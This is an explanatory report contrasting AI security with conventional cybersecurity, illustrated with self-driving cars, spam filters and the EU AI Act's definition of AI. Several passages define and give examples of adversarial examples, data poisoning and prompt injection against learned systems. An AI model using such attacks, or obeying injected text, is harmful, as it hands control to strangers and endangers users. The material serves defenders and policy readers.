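# How AI security differs from cybersecurity

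## What security protects and how a learned system is made

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks, software and data against deliberate misuse, theft, alteration or disruption. AI security has the same aim but covers only systems that get their behaviour from data rather than from rules people wrote. It protects them against people who try to manipulate what they do, tamper with the data they learned from, or extract what they contain. The two overlap a good deal because AI systems run on ordinary computers, which attackers can break into in the usual ways. People disagree about how much risk remains once those computers are secure.

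A driverless car might go straight through a stop sign because an intruder got into its computer and changed its software. It might also do so because someone put a few stickers on the sign, and the software, exactly as the manufacturer shipped it, mistook the sign for a speed limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists that kind of misreading among the well-known failures of image recognition. Whether the second case counts as hacking depends on what security protects and on how the car learned to recognise signs.

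### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

US law defines information security as protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Under this definition, which NIST's *information security* glossary entry reproduces, the protection should provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary page from the Open Source Security Foundation, has a line on each property, and a car can illustrate all three.

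Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. A thief violates it by copying a car's trip history and learning from it when the owner is away. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information. An intruder violates it by editing the car's stored map so that a 30 zone is listed as 70. Availability means that people can access and use information when they need it. An attacker violates it by flooding the manufacturer's servers with junk requests until owners can no longer unlock their cars by phone, even though every record stays secret and correct.

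### Attackers, policies and vulnerabilities

An asset is anything worth protecting. According to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cybersecurity agencies (NCSC and CISA) published with partners from some fifteen other countries, an AI system's assets include the model, its data, users' feedback, prompts, logs, and the developers' assessments of how the system fails. Those assessments need protection because a list of known failures would help an attacker.

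An attacker is someone who causes harm on purpose. Purpose is what separates security from safety, which also covers harm that nobody intended.

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. Vassilev and colleagues similarly sort attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. For the stop sign, a plausible threat model has an attacker who wants cars to run through one junction, can reach the sign with a ladder, cannot touch any car, and knows little about the software. Specifying the attacker matters because a defence that works very well against one can be useless against another. For example, locking down the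 car's radio link stops someone who wants to send it false commands, but not someone who tampers with the sign.

A security policy is the set of rules about what a system may do and for whom. Companies write down some of these rules, such as which employees may open the payroll file, and leave others unwritten because they seem obvious.

The usual definition of a vulnerability builds on this idea. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates the handling of newly found software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Besides programming mistakes, it lists design decisions, configuration choices, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment as possible causes.

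Read literally, that definition covers the stickers. The rule that a stranger may not decide where cars stop is unwritten, but everyone assumes it, and the way the car reads signs lets a stranger break it. Whether every such error counts as a vulnerability is disputed. Related terms fit less well. A sticker is not software, so it falls outside CERT/CC's definition of an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect.

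### Software that people write

In conventional software, people write out the rules. For example, a car's speed warning sounds a chime if the car's speed is greater than the limit. A programmer wrote that rule, and other programmers can read it and, if it is wrong, find the line and change it.

The same goes for many security flaws. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can sometimes take control of the machine. Programmers fix this by checking the length before copying. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place and makes the flaw harder to use, for instance by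 filtering the code's input. A fix depends on there being vulnerable code to remove.

A rule for recognising a stop sign is hard to write by hand. The camera produces a grid of numbers, one set for each point in the picture, and the rule has to work at dusk, in rain, from an angle, and when a branch covers part of the sign. Developers gave up on writing such a rule and fitted one to examples instead.

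### Software that comes from training

The guidelines from the UK NCSC and CISA define machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, partly by the fact that computers recognise patterns in data without a human having to program the rules explicitly.

Suppose a program boils each picture down to two measurements, how red the object is (r) and how many corners it has (c), and combines them into a score:

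s = w₁r + w₂c + b

A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into the probability that the object is a stop sign. The programmer chooses this form, and training sets the values of the parameters w₁, w₂ and b.

To do that, the developers need many example pictures, each labelled with the right answer. They also need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the program is. For a picture that shows a stop sign, a common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the program gives to a stop sign being there. The loss is about 0.51 when p is 0.6, about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, which is a confident mistake. For pictures of other things the loss is −ln(1 − p), which penalises false alarms in the same way. The average loss over all the examples is a single number, L.

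Training then consists of making L smaller. The parameters start at arbitrary values. For each one, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times. The developers then test the result on pictures they held back from training, and if it does well enough, they deploy it.

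An image-recognition network for a car takes in raw pixels instead of two measurements, and it may have many millions of parameters, but it learns by essentially this procedure. So does a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, except that nobody has to label the training text. The training program gives the model a stretch of text with the continuation missing, and the original text supplies the right answer. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on more specific material, for example to make it follow instructions.

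People still write the training program, decide on the general form of the function, pick the loss and gather the examples, but nobody writes the fitted function itself. The file that holds a trained network contains only numbers, with no line about stop signs to read or correct. The British and American guidelines therefore ask developers to check what goes into a model's training, on the grounds that "training data defines system behaviour".

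The loss measures error only on the collected examples. A low loss, confirmed on the held-back pictures, is good evidence that the car will read ordinary signs on ordinary roads, but poor evidence about signs designed to fool it, because the collection contained none. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. They know of no comparable proofs for the widely used learning algorithms, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work in practice.

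A learned system can still have the older kind of flaw. Spring and colleagues mention a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a popular library for building such systems. The flaw has an ordinary entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the existing process for reporting and patching flaws works well for it.

### Was it hacking?

An attacker who cannot touch a learned system's code can still reach it through what it takes in, either while it is learning or afterwards. Three attacks of this sort come up constantly:

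- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned system gets it wrong.
- A prompt injection is text that someone places in material a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and that the model then follows as an instruction.
- Data poisoning is tampering with training data in order to change what a system learns.

The car at the junction could have missed the sign for several reasons. If an intruder altered the car's software or replaced its parameter file, that is a conventional cyberattack. If someone put stickers on the sign, they made an adversarial example. If someone slipped mislabelled pictures into the manufacturer's training data a year earlier, the cause is data poisoning, and the car is running the parameters the manufacturer meant to install. If low sun shone into the camera, it is a safety failure with no attacker. If someone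 stole the sign, that is a crime, but a human driver would have missed the sign too.

"Hacked" describes the intruder's attack well, but whether it describes the stickers depends on how integrity is defined. On the traditional definition, integrity fails when someone improperly changes information. The stickers leave the car's code, parameters and maps unchanged, so a check for unauthorised changes would find none. Vassilev and colleagues use a broader definition for AI, under which an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. The stickers meet this definition, but applying it requires someone to say what the system's intended objectives are, which is easy for a car reading a stop sign and much harder for a chatbot.

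The other two properties change less, and availability keeps its meaning. Researchers in this area tend to call confidentiality "privacy", and they include cases where someone works out facts about the training data just by questioning the finished model. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system produces.

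### Four meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" is confusing because people use it for at least four different things. In December 2025, NIST released preliminary draft guidelines that separate three of them: securing AI systems, using AI to defend computers, and thwarting attackers who use AI.

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives current examples of how both defenders and attackers use AI in ordinary computer security. Defenders use it to analyse network traffic and find flaws in source code. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords and no second login step. In a June 2026 case, AI agents, which are systems that take actions instead of only giving answers, tested malicious code against different security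 products in a laboratory. An older analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew the same distinctions before highly automated attacks had occurred. Those distinctions have held up better than its caution about when such attacks would arrive. In GAO's cases, AI is a tool, and the targets are mostly conventional computers and software.

Spring and colleagues distinguish "security for automated reasoning" from "automated reasoning for security". One system can involve both. A spam filter that learns from users' mail uses AI to defend computers, and a spammer who poisons that mail is attacking an AI system. The first poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues record, from 2006 and 2008, targeted a generator of signatures for detecting computer worms and a spam classifier, both of which are security tools.

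The fourth meaning comes from national security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the renaming as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence. In this sense, "AI security" mainly means protecting the country and its citizens from AI. The institute also works on attacks against AI systems, and one of its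 researchers, Xander Davies, is a co-author of the NIST catalogue.

In this report, AI security means protecting learned systems against deliberate manipulation of their behaviour, training data or contents. Other meanings of the term appear only where they are relevant to this one.

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST (2026) has adopted the new terms, and its draft successor to the 2025 catalogue, open for comment until December 18, covers the security of "SI systems". The draft is still about attacks on machine learning, now with a focus on agents.

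## Which tasks AI performs that conventional software does not

Electronics control almost everything in a modern car, so engineers have usually secured cars like other digital systems, by keeping intruders out. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a joint report by the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that this is necessary but not enough. It focuses on the components that take over a driver's work of interpreting the road and deciding what to do. These components follow "implicit rules" derived from statistics on large collections of data, and the report's central claim is that such rules bring their own risks in addition to the usual ones.

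Whether they are right depends on how much these components differ from the rest of the car's software. Cars also find routes and hold a steady speed, using software that programmers wrote without training data.

### Why nobody writes the rule for "pedestrian"

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that defines a pedestrian as an upright shape between one and two metres tall, with two legs, on or near the road. That rule misses someone in a wheelchair, a child crouching to pick up a ball, and a man carrying a door. It also matches a cardboard figure in front of a shop. The programmer can add a rule for each exception, but those rules have exceptions too.

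Dede and colleagues describe several kinds of variation that this approach cannot handle. Light and weather change how a stop sign looks, and objects differ in shape, colour, texture and orientation. The meaning of an object can also depend on context. Some signs apply only at certain times, and a car reflected in a shop window is not a car in the road.

Hand-written methods had some success. Older sign readers measured features that people had picked, mainly colour and outline. Lane-keeping systems built on hand-picked features were reliable enough that carmakers were still using them in 2021, probably because painted lines vary much less in appearance than people do. Convolutional networks, which learn from labelled pictures what edges, shapes and textures to look for, did better on most other objects.

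Deciding how to drive is hard to program because people don't fully agree on how a car should brake, whereas they agree on who is a pedestrian and lack only a rule for identifying one. Ashok Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, explains that Tesla, where he leads the AI team, used to build separate hand-designed modules because they were easier to debug. The company gave them up partly because it could not write down what people want. In one of his examples, braking late saves time and braking early is more comfortable, and the right balance varies with speed and situation. In another, a car on a two-way road avoids a puddle by moving briefly into the oncoming lane. To program that, someone would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to using the wrong side of the road, then adjust both for visibility and traffic.

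Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, makes a similar point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He doubts that anyone could list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was signalling, and the software discarded everything else. Waymo's system now learns in training which information to keep. Both men have a product to promote, but Tesla also abandoned hand-written code that worked, which is decent evidence that the difficulty is real.

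### Three tests of difference

Three questions help to tell such tasks from ordinary computing.

- **Who wrote the rule?** If people did, someone can read it and correct a bad line. If a training program fitted it to examples, anyone who can change the examples can change the rule.
- **Can anyone specify the right answer in advance?** A specification is a statement, fixed in advance, of what a system must output for each input. "Put these names in alphabetical order" comes close to being one. "Find the pedestrians" does not, because it leaves every doubtful case open.
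- **Who judges whether an output is correct?** A short program can check that a list is in order. Checking that a shape really is a pedestrian takes a person, and two people may disagree about whether a car should have changed lanes.

Programs with fitted parameters often perform tasks that have no specification of the right answer, but the two don't always go together. Software that suggests a diagnosis can run on hand-written rules and still have no such specification. A learned method for holding a car at exactly 100 km/h has fitted parameters, but anyone can measure whether it meets its target.

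### Five functions of one car

Dede and colleagues divide driving into functions and match each with the techniques used for it. They relied mainly on published research because manufacturers release little information, so their account may not describe every car on the road in 2021.

Sign recognition was already a job for learned systems. Each sign has one correct meaning, set by the authority that put it up, but no specification maps a camera's pixel values to that meaning. People supply the mapping by labelling pictures. This is also why stickers on a sign can make the system misread it without any change to its code.

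**Tracking** means following an object from one camera frame to the next and predicting where it will go. The traditional method uses a simple model of motion. If a cyclist is 20 metres ahead and approaching at 5 metres per second, the model predicts a distance of 19.5 metres a tenth of a second later. If the sensors then measure 19.3 metres, the program uses a value in between. In 2021, recurrent networks, which learn typical movements from recordings, were gradually replacing probabilistic models of this general kind. A prediction can be checked without human judgement by comparing it with where the object is a moment later.

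**Behaviour planning** chooses what the car should do next. For a left turn, the car might stop before the junction, watch the oncoming traffic, check for pedestrians, wait for a gap and then go. Programmers can write this as a finite state machine, a list of behaviours with conditions for moving from one to another. By 2021 researchers had also trained neural networks to plan, either by imitating human drivers or by trial and error in simulators. Dede and colleagues judged that learned planning was in its infancy, and they thought machine learning was not yet mature enough for commercial cars to use in the related task of choosing an exact path. Engineers can write a safety measure directly into a traditional planner, but they have trouble making sure that a neural network has learned it.

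**Route search** is a clear example of conventional software. The program treats the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and the roads between them are links, each with a number such as its travel time in minutes. Suppose a drive from A to D takes 4 minutes and then 5 through B, or 3 and then 7 through C. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, always extends the fastest unfinished route. It reaches C after 3 minutes and calculates that D would take 10 that way. It then extends the route through B, which reaches D in 9 minutes, and stops because no unfinished route is faster.

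A second program can check this answer. It adds up the chosen route and confirms that no road offers a shortcut. Writing d for the time needed to reach a junction from A, and w(u, v) for the time along the road from u to v, every road must satisfy:

d(v) ≤ d(u) + w(u, v)

Real maps have millions of links, so navigation software uses faster search methods, but the definition of the best route stays the same. An attacker can still send a car the wrong way with false traffic reports, but the program is then computing the right answer from false data. With the stickers, the program misinterprets an accurate camera picture.

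**Speed control** turns the chosen speed into commands for the engine and brakes. A common method is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here e is the gap between the target speed and the measured speed, and u is the command. The first term grows with the gap, the second builds up if the car keeps falling short, for example on a hill, and the third depends on how fast the gap is changing and helps prevent overshooting. A speedometer is enough to judge the result. Researchers had shown that learning could improve control at high speeds, where wind and tyre friction make it harder, but in 2021 Dede and colleagues found no such methods in commercial vehicles.

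### What changed by 2026

Dede and colleagues already mentioned end-to-end systems as a research trend. These replace the chain of separate modules with one network that developers train as a whole, so an error in the final driving command leads to adjustments all the way back to how the network processes the camera image. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how the idea moved into ordinary cars. Early end-to-end systems, from 2004 and 2016, could steer only in fairly simple conditions. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched city driving first and finished the change only at the end of September 2024.

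Tesla's network takes in video and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration command. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input contains about two billion tokens (small units of data) and that the output contains about two. The network no longer has to identify vehicles or road edges as a separate step, although engineers can have it output them. According to release notes that Teslarati reproduced, Tesla moved some route-finding into the network in October 2025 so that the car could respond to blocked roads and detours as it encountered them. Elluswamy's list of inputs still includes the route, so another program probably plans the trip.

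*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes three components of Waymo's driving system. The first combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar to locate objects quickly. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. Waymo trains all three together, end to end. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo pointed out in a podcast interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that "end to end" describes how a system is trained, not how many parts it has. Separate parts make testing easier, because engineers who know what was on the road can check whether the first component found it.

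| Function | Usual method in 2021 | Newest systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | Learned | Learned |
| Tracking | Hand-designed motion models, with learned ones spreading | Learned, sometimes with no separate tracking step |
| Behaviour planning | Largely hand-written in commercial cars | Learned, often with a separate safety check |
| Route search | Graph search | At Tesla, a supplied route plus learned handling of detours |
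| Speed control | Control formulas | At Tesla, learned as far as the acceleration command |

Moving a function into the network changes its results on the three tests, and route search shows why a company might accept that. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's routes can be logically correct but hard to drive in heavy traffic, for instance when the car joins a main avenue just before it has to cross several lanes to turn. Finding the shortest path on a graph is a problem with an exact answer, but it leaves out lanes and traffic. A learned system can take both into account, but then no simple inequality shows that its choice was best.

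Speed limits show a drawback of using a neural network. The same source reports that Tesla's system sometimes obeys a lower posted limit outside the hours when it applies. The law specifies the right answer, and a programmer could write the time condition in one line, but a network that goes from pixels to acceleration has no obvious place for that line. Tesla's remedy is more training. Release notes from June 2026 in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) list a change to the network that expands its understanding of traffic signs.

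The way developers judge correctness has changed as well. They usually begin with imitation, in which the right answer is whatever a competent human driver did. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions, mostly in simulation, and scores higher for outcomes such as larger safety margins and smoother driving. They then have to evaluate the result, which Elluswamy calls the most difficult of the problems he discusses. Tesla reruns past failures in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Waymo uses a learned Critic to look for poor driving across millions of real miles a week. Without one, the driving system risks "grading its own homework", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The Critic is worth protecting too, since an attacker who corrupted its training data might get bad driving approved.

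Some self-driving systems still use written rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo therefore has a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, although the company describes that layer as AI-based too. NVIDIA and Mercedes run a conventional rule-based system beside the learned one and switch to it when confidence drops. This should help in unfamiliar situations but may help less against an attacker, because adversarial examples often produce wrong answers with high confidence. In cars that need supervision, the driver is a further check.

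Dede and colleagues' claim has therefore become more important since 2021. At that time it applied mainly to perception in cars, but in the newest systems it also covers most driving decisions.

### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line because it applies only to AI systems and so needs a definition that excludes ordinary software. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce results such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions. The system can adapt after release but need not. The decisive element is the "capability to infer", which recital 12, an explanatory passage, connects with deriving models or algorithms from data. The recital excludes systems that simply carry out rules defined solely by people.

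The recital also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode knowledge and the system draws conclusions from it, so a system can count as AI even when people wrote its rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude four groups of software from the definition: systems that improve mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good-enough solutions), and simple predictions such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

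The distinction that matters for security is whether a system's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Four familiar programs show how classifying systems by task compares with this distinction.

#### A spam filter

Suppose a spam filter adds up the weights of the suspicious words in a message, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability with the same formula as the earlier stop-sign program. This method is called logistic regression. Training has set the weight of "prize" to 2, the weight of "transfer" to 1.5, and b to −1. A message with both words scores 2.5, which means a 92% probability of spam. If the sender misspells both words, the filter has no weights for them, so the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%.

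The study of attacks on machine learning began with tricks like this, and Dede and colleagues date it to work on spam filters in 2004. The same misspellings would also get past a hand-written list of banned words, because nobody has a specification of spam and any list of words is only a substitute for one. But because a fitted filter learns its weights from data, a spammer can also attack the weights by getting spam into the training data with the label "not spam", which is called poisoning.

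For security purposes, a spam filter trained on labelled emails is clearly a learned system, though it is unclear whether it legally counts as AI. The Commission gives such a filter as an example of AI, but a few pages later it lists logistic regression among the methods outside the definition, on the grounds that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, explain why the exclusion is confusing. The Commission grants that the excluded models can infer, while recital 12 treats inference as the very thing that goes beyond basic data processing. They propose a scale for how much the data shape a system:

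- Level 0: people fix the whole rule.
- Level 1: people fix its form, and data set the numbers.
- Level 2: data choose among forms that people have listed.
- Level 3: data build the structure, as in a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of learned questions.
- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its input, as in deep neural networks.

Logistic regression is at level 1. Under one reading of the guidelines, level 1 is outside the Act, level 3 and above are inside, and level 2 is in between. Under the other reading, fitting the numbers is enough for the Act to apply.

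The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that logistic regression is covered when it helps make decisions about people, such as who qualifies for public benefits. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025) calls the classification arbitrary, because a neural network can do nearly the same job with similar techniques on a larger scale. The recital's wording favours including the filter, because the filter's weights come from data.

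#### An expert system

An expert system for medical diagnosis contains rules that doctors dictated, for instance that a fever and a stiff neck call for a meningitis test. An inference engine, which is ordinary code, applies the rules to a patient's symptoms. The Commission's guidelines give early systems of this kind as a prominent example of AI, but they also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart. *EU*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, objects that some expert systems are just deterministic tools that follow rules.

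A rule-based diagnosis system is conventional software from a security point of view, because its rules aren't learned from examples. An attacker can lie about symptoms or break in and change a rule, but there is no training data to poison, and a hospital that finds a bad rule can rewrite it. The system is harder to test than a route finder, since it has no specification of the right diagnosis and doctors have to judge its advice.

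#### A chess engine

A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, a method called minimax. It can't search to the end of most games, so it uses a hand-written formula to score the positions where it stops, perhaps counting a pawn as 1, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The Commission excludes such programs as classical heuristics, even though its own list of AI techniques includes "search and optimisation methods". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticises the examples for lacking an obvious underlying logic, and the exclusion of chess programs despite that list supports the criticism.

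A chess engine that uses a hand-written formula is conventional software under both the legal and the security definitions, because people wrote its rules. Chess also shows that AI tasks differ from others in lacking exact rules, not in being harder. The game is hard, but its rules define exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can play well without learning from examples. Recognising a pedestrian is easy for a child but has no such rules. If the programmers replace the formula with a network fitted to millions of positions, as many modern engines do, the engine becomes AI under the security definition, and most likely under the legal one too, although it plays the same game.

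#### A cruise control

Basic cruise control is conventional software because it holds a set speed with a formula, such as a PID controller, which fits the Commission's description of fixed, human-programmed rules. Although engineers may tune the formula's three constants on a test track, which is a little like training, they tune them toward a target that anyone can check on a speedometer. An engineer can also work out how the controller will respond to any difference between the car's speed and the set speed.

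Adaptive cruise control also keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, so it has to detect that vehicle. If it does this with a camera and a trained network, it contains a learned system as well as a formula. An attacker could try to make the network fail to detect the car ahead without changing the formula.

### Where the two lines part

| System | Learned system? | AI under the Commission's guidelines? |
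|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression spam filter | Yes | Unclear |
| Medical expert system | No | Usually yes |
| Chess engine with hand-written scoring | No | No |
| Basic cruise control | No | No |

The lines between AI and conventional software differ partly because they serve different purposes. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it puts no requirements on the great majority of AI systems. An expert system that gives bad medical advice can hurt patients whoever wrote its rules, so there is a reasonable case for covering it. Someone planning its defences cares more about what an attacker could change and how.

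The gap matters most where the guidelines exclude systems that do learn. For example, the Commission excludes a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, because its adjustments make an established method more efficient. Yet if the network learns from past demand, a customer might get more capacity by generating fake traffic. Even a plain average can be manipulated this way. A shop that forecasts tomorrow's sales by averaging the last ten days will predict 20 units if it sold 20 each day, but 28 if fake orders raised one of those days to 100.

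Inspecting a finished product does not always reveal whether it raises AI security concerns or only conventional cybersecurity ones. Poretschkin and Naeven give the example of a credit scorecard, a small table that adds 5 points for a monthly income of at least 10,000 and subtracts 29 for two or more recent late payments. A bank's analysts could have written the table from experience, or a program could have fitted it to records of past loans, and the numbers might be the same. An applicant who lies about their income would fool both versions, but only the fitted version gives an attacker a reason to tamper with the loan records before the bank creates the table.

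## When an error in a learned system counts as a vulnerability

A bank's scorecard makes an error when it approves a loan that the borrower never repays, even if the scorecard has no bug and nobody attacked it. An error is a wrong output, whereas a bug is a mistake that people made in a program and can find and correct. A vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy.

Not every error is a vulnerability, and a system can be vulnerable even when it works as intended. A misspelt menu item is a bug but harms nobody's security. A router that ships with the password "admin" does what its programmers intended, but the CVE Program, which runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the main public catalogue of known flaws, classes insecure default settings as vulnerabilities in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). A language model that recites a private letter from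 its training data may get every word right and still breach confidentiality.

Learned systems make many errors even when their code runs as intended. Not all of these errors are security problems, and some argue that nobody can reliably tell which ones are.

### The argument from missing specifications

1. A vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy.
2. For most inputs to a learned system, nobody has specified the correct output.
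3. So it is often unclear which wrong outputs violate a policy.

A learned system's wrong answer counts as a vulnerability only if someone can use it to gain access, block a service or break some other rule. The CVE Program uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, alongside narrower wording about weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also tells the organisations that assign CVE identifiers not to count behaviour that has no security impact.

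The second premise is mostly true, but it matters more for some systems than for others. Anyone who looks at a stop sign can tell when a self-driving car has misread it, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was wrong.

The argument's step to its conclusion is weak because a security policy only has to rule out a few results, while a specification has to cover every input. "Never show one customer another customer's orders" is a clear rule even if nobody can say what the best reply to a customer would be. The argument therefore does not apply to flaws that leak data or run an attacker's code. It still applies where the wrong output is itself the harm, as with a misread sign or an insult.

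A security policy may be implicit, like the rule that strangers must not decide where cars stop, but only where people agree on the rule. They may disagree about what a chatbot should write. A novelist may want it to produce a vicious insult, for example, while a school does not. A better candidate for an implicit policy is that people without permission must not be able to choose the system's output. If the policy were simply that the system should be right, every error would be a vulnerability and the word would be useless.

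Spring and colleagues suggest an acceptable error rate as another possible criterion. Suppose a carmaker tolerates one missed stop sign in 10,000. Its cars pass a million signs a day and normally miss 20, under the limit of 100. Then someone puts stickers on a sign that 50 cars pass each day, and all 50 miss it and fail to stop. The total rises to 70, which is still within the limit. An average over ordinary traffic is therefore the wrong measure, and the limit would have to hold for inputs that an attacker picks. Spring and colleagues also concede that security analysts find it hard to reason about policies based on probabilities.

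Whether an error counts as a vulnerability can also change while the software stays the same. Spring and colleagues repeat their co-author Allen Householder's example that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented aeroplanes. Similarly, a road-sign classifier in a laboratory had no vulnerability to stickers on signs until someone put it in a car.

### A vulnerability note about a training method

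In March 2020 CERT/CC tried out the broad reading of "vulnerability" in a public note, VU#425163, about networks trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss. According to the note, an attacker who can influence what such a network classifies can make a small change to an input and get a label of the attacker's choosing. The attack took anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC's examples were speech recognition that transcribes words nobody spoke, face recognition that printed glasses can fool, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road.

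CERT/CC wrote that an adversary who can interact with such a system can "always" fool it. That overstates the evidence, which consisted of many successful attacks rather than a proof that covers every network.

The note names no vendor. CERT/CC normally warns the makers of a flawed product before publishing an advisory, but it considered this one too generic for that because the advisory doesn't describe a particular product. CERT/CC also pointed out that companies tend not to reveal which algorithms they use.

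Security teams rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines answers to questions such as whether an attacker needs a password. The CERT/CC note has a base score of 0, which would normally mean no impact, even though its text mentions cars changing lanes. Every answer behind the score is blank, so the 0 appears to come from an unfinished form rather than a judgement of severity. CERT/CC doesn't explain the blanks, but the likely reason is that the impact depends on what the network does and what system it belongs to, as the note says.

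CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended two general measures. The first is adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered examples to the training data. This makes attacks much harder but offers no guarantee. The second is to surround the network with other protections, as with any software. CERT/CC warned against some popular alternatives, such as cleaning up the input before the network processes it, because they fail once the attacker knows about them.

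### What if such flaws had CVE identifiers?

Three of the note's four authors then joined April Galyardt in a thought experiment, which became the paper by Spring and colleagues. VU#425163 has only CERT/CC's own number. What would happen if it had a CVE identifier too? The question is practical, because a great deal hangs on these identifiers. Scanning tools look them up, and when US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed. The paper follows the flaw through the six stages of handling a vulnerability:

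1. **Discovery** would hardly change. Researchers had already written more than 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014, and they would now count as vulnerability researchers.
2. **Intake** includes setting priorities, usually with a CVSS score. An attacker might work remotely, automatically, without a password and without any help from the user, and a fooled car might crash. Under CVSS's "reasonable worst case" rule, that comes to 10.0, the maximum. The authors suspect that the fault lies with CVSS.
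3. **Analysis** should find the cause and a countermeasure, and both were open research problems. An organisation would also have to know which of its products use the algorithm.
4. **Coordination** means telling the right people. No list existed of who used what, and the flaw was already public.
5. **Disclosure** would bring a clash of habits. Security researchers usually give a company time to prepare a fix, while machine-learning researchers publish straight away.
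6. **Response** would be frustrating. A scanner probably couldn't detect the flaw, and an owner who found it by hand could only accept the risk, add protection around the system or stop using it.

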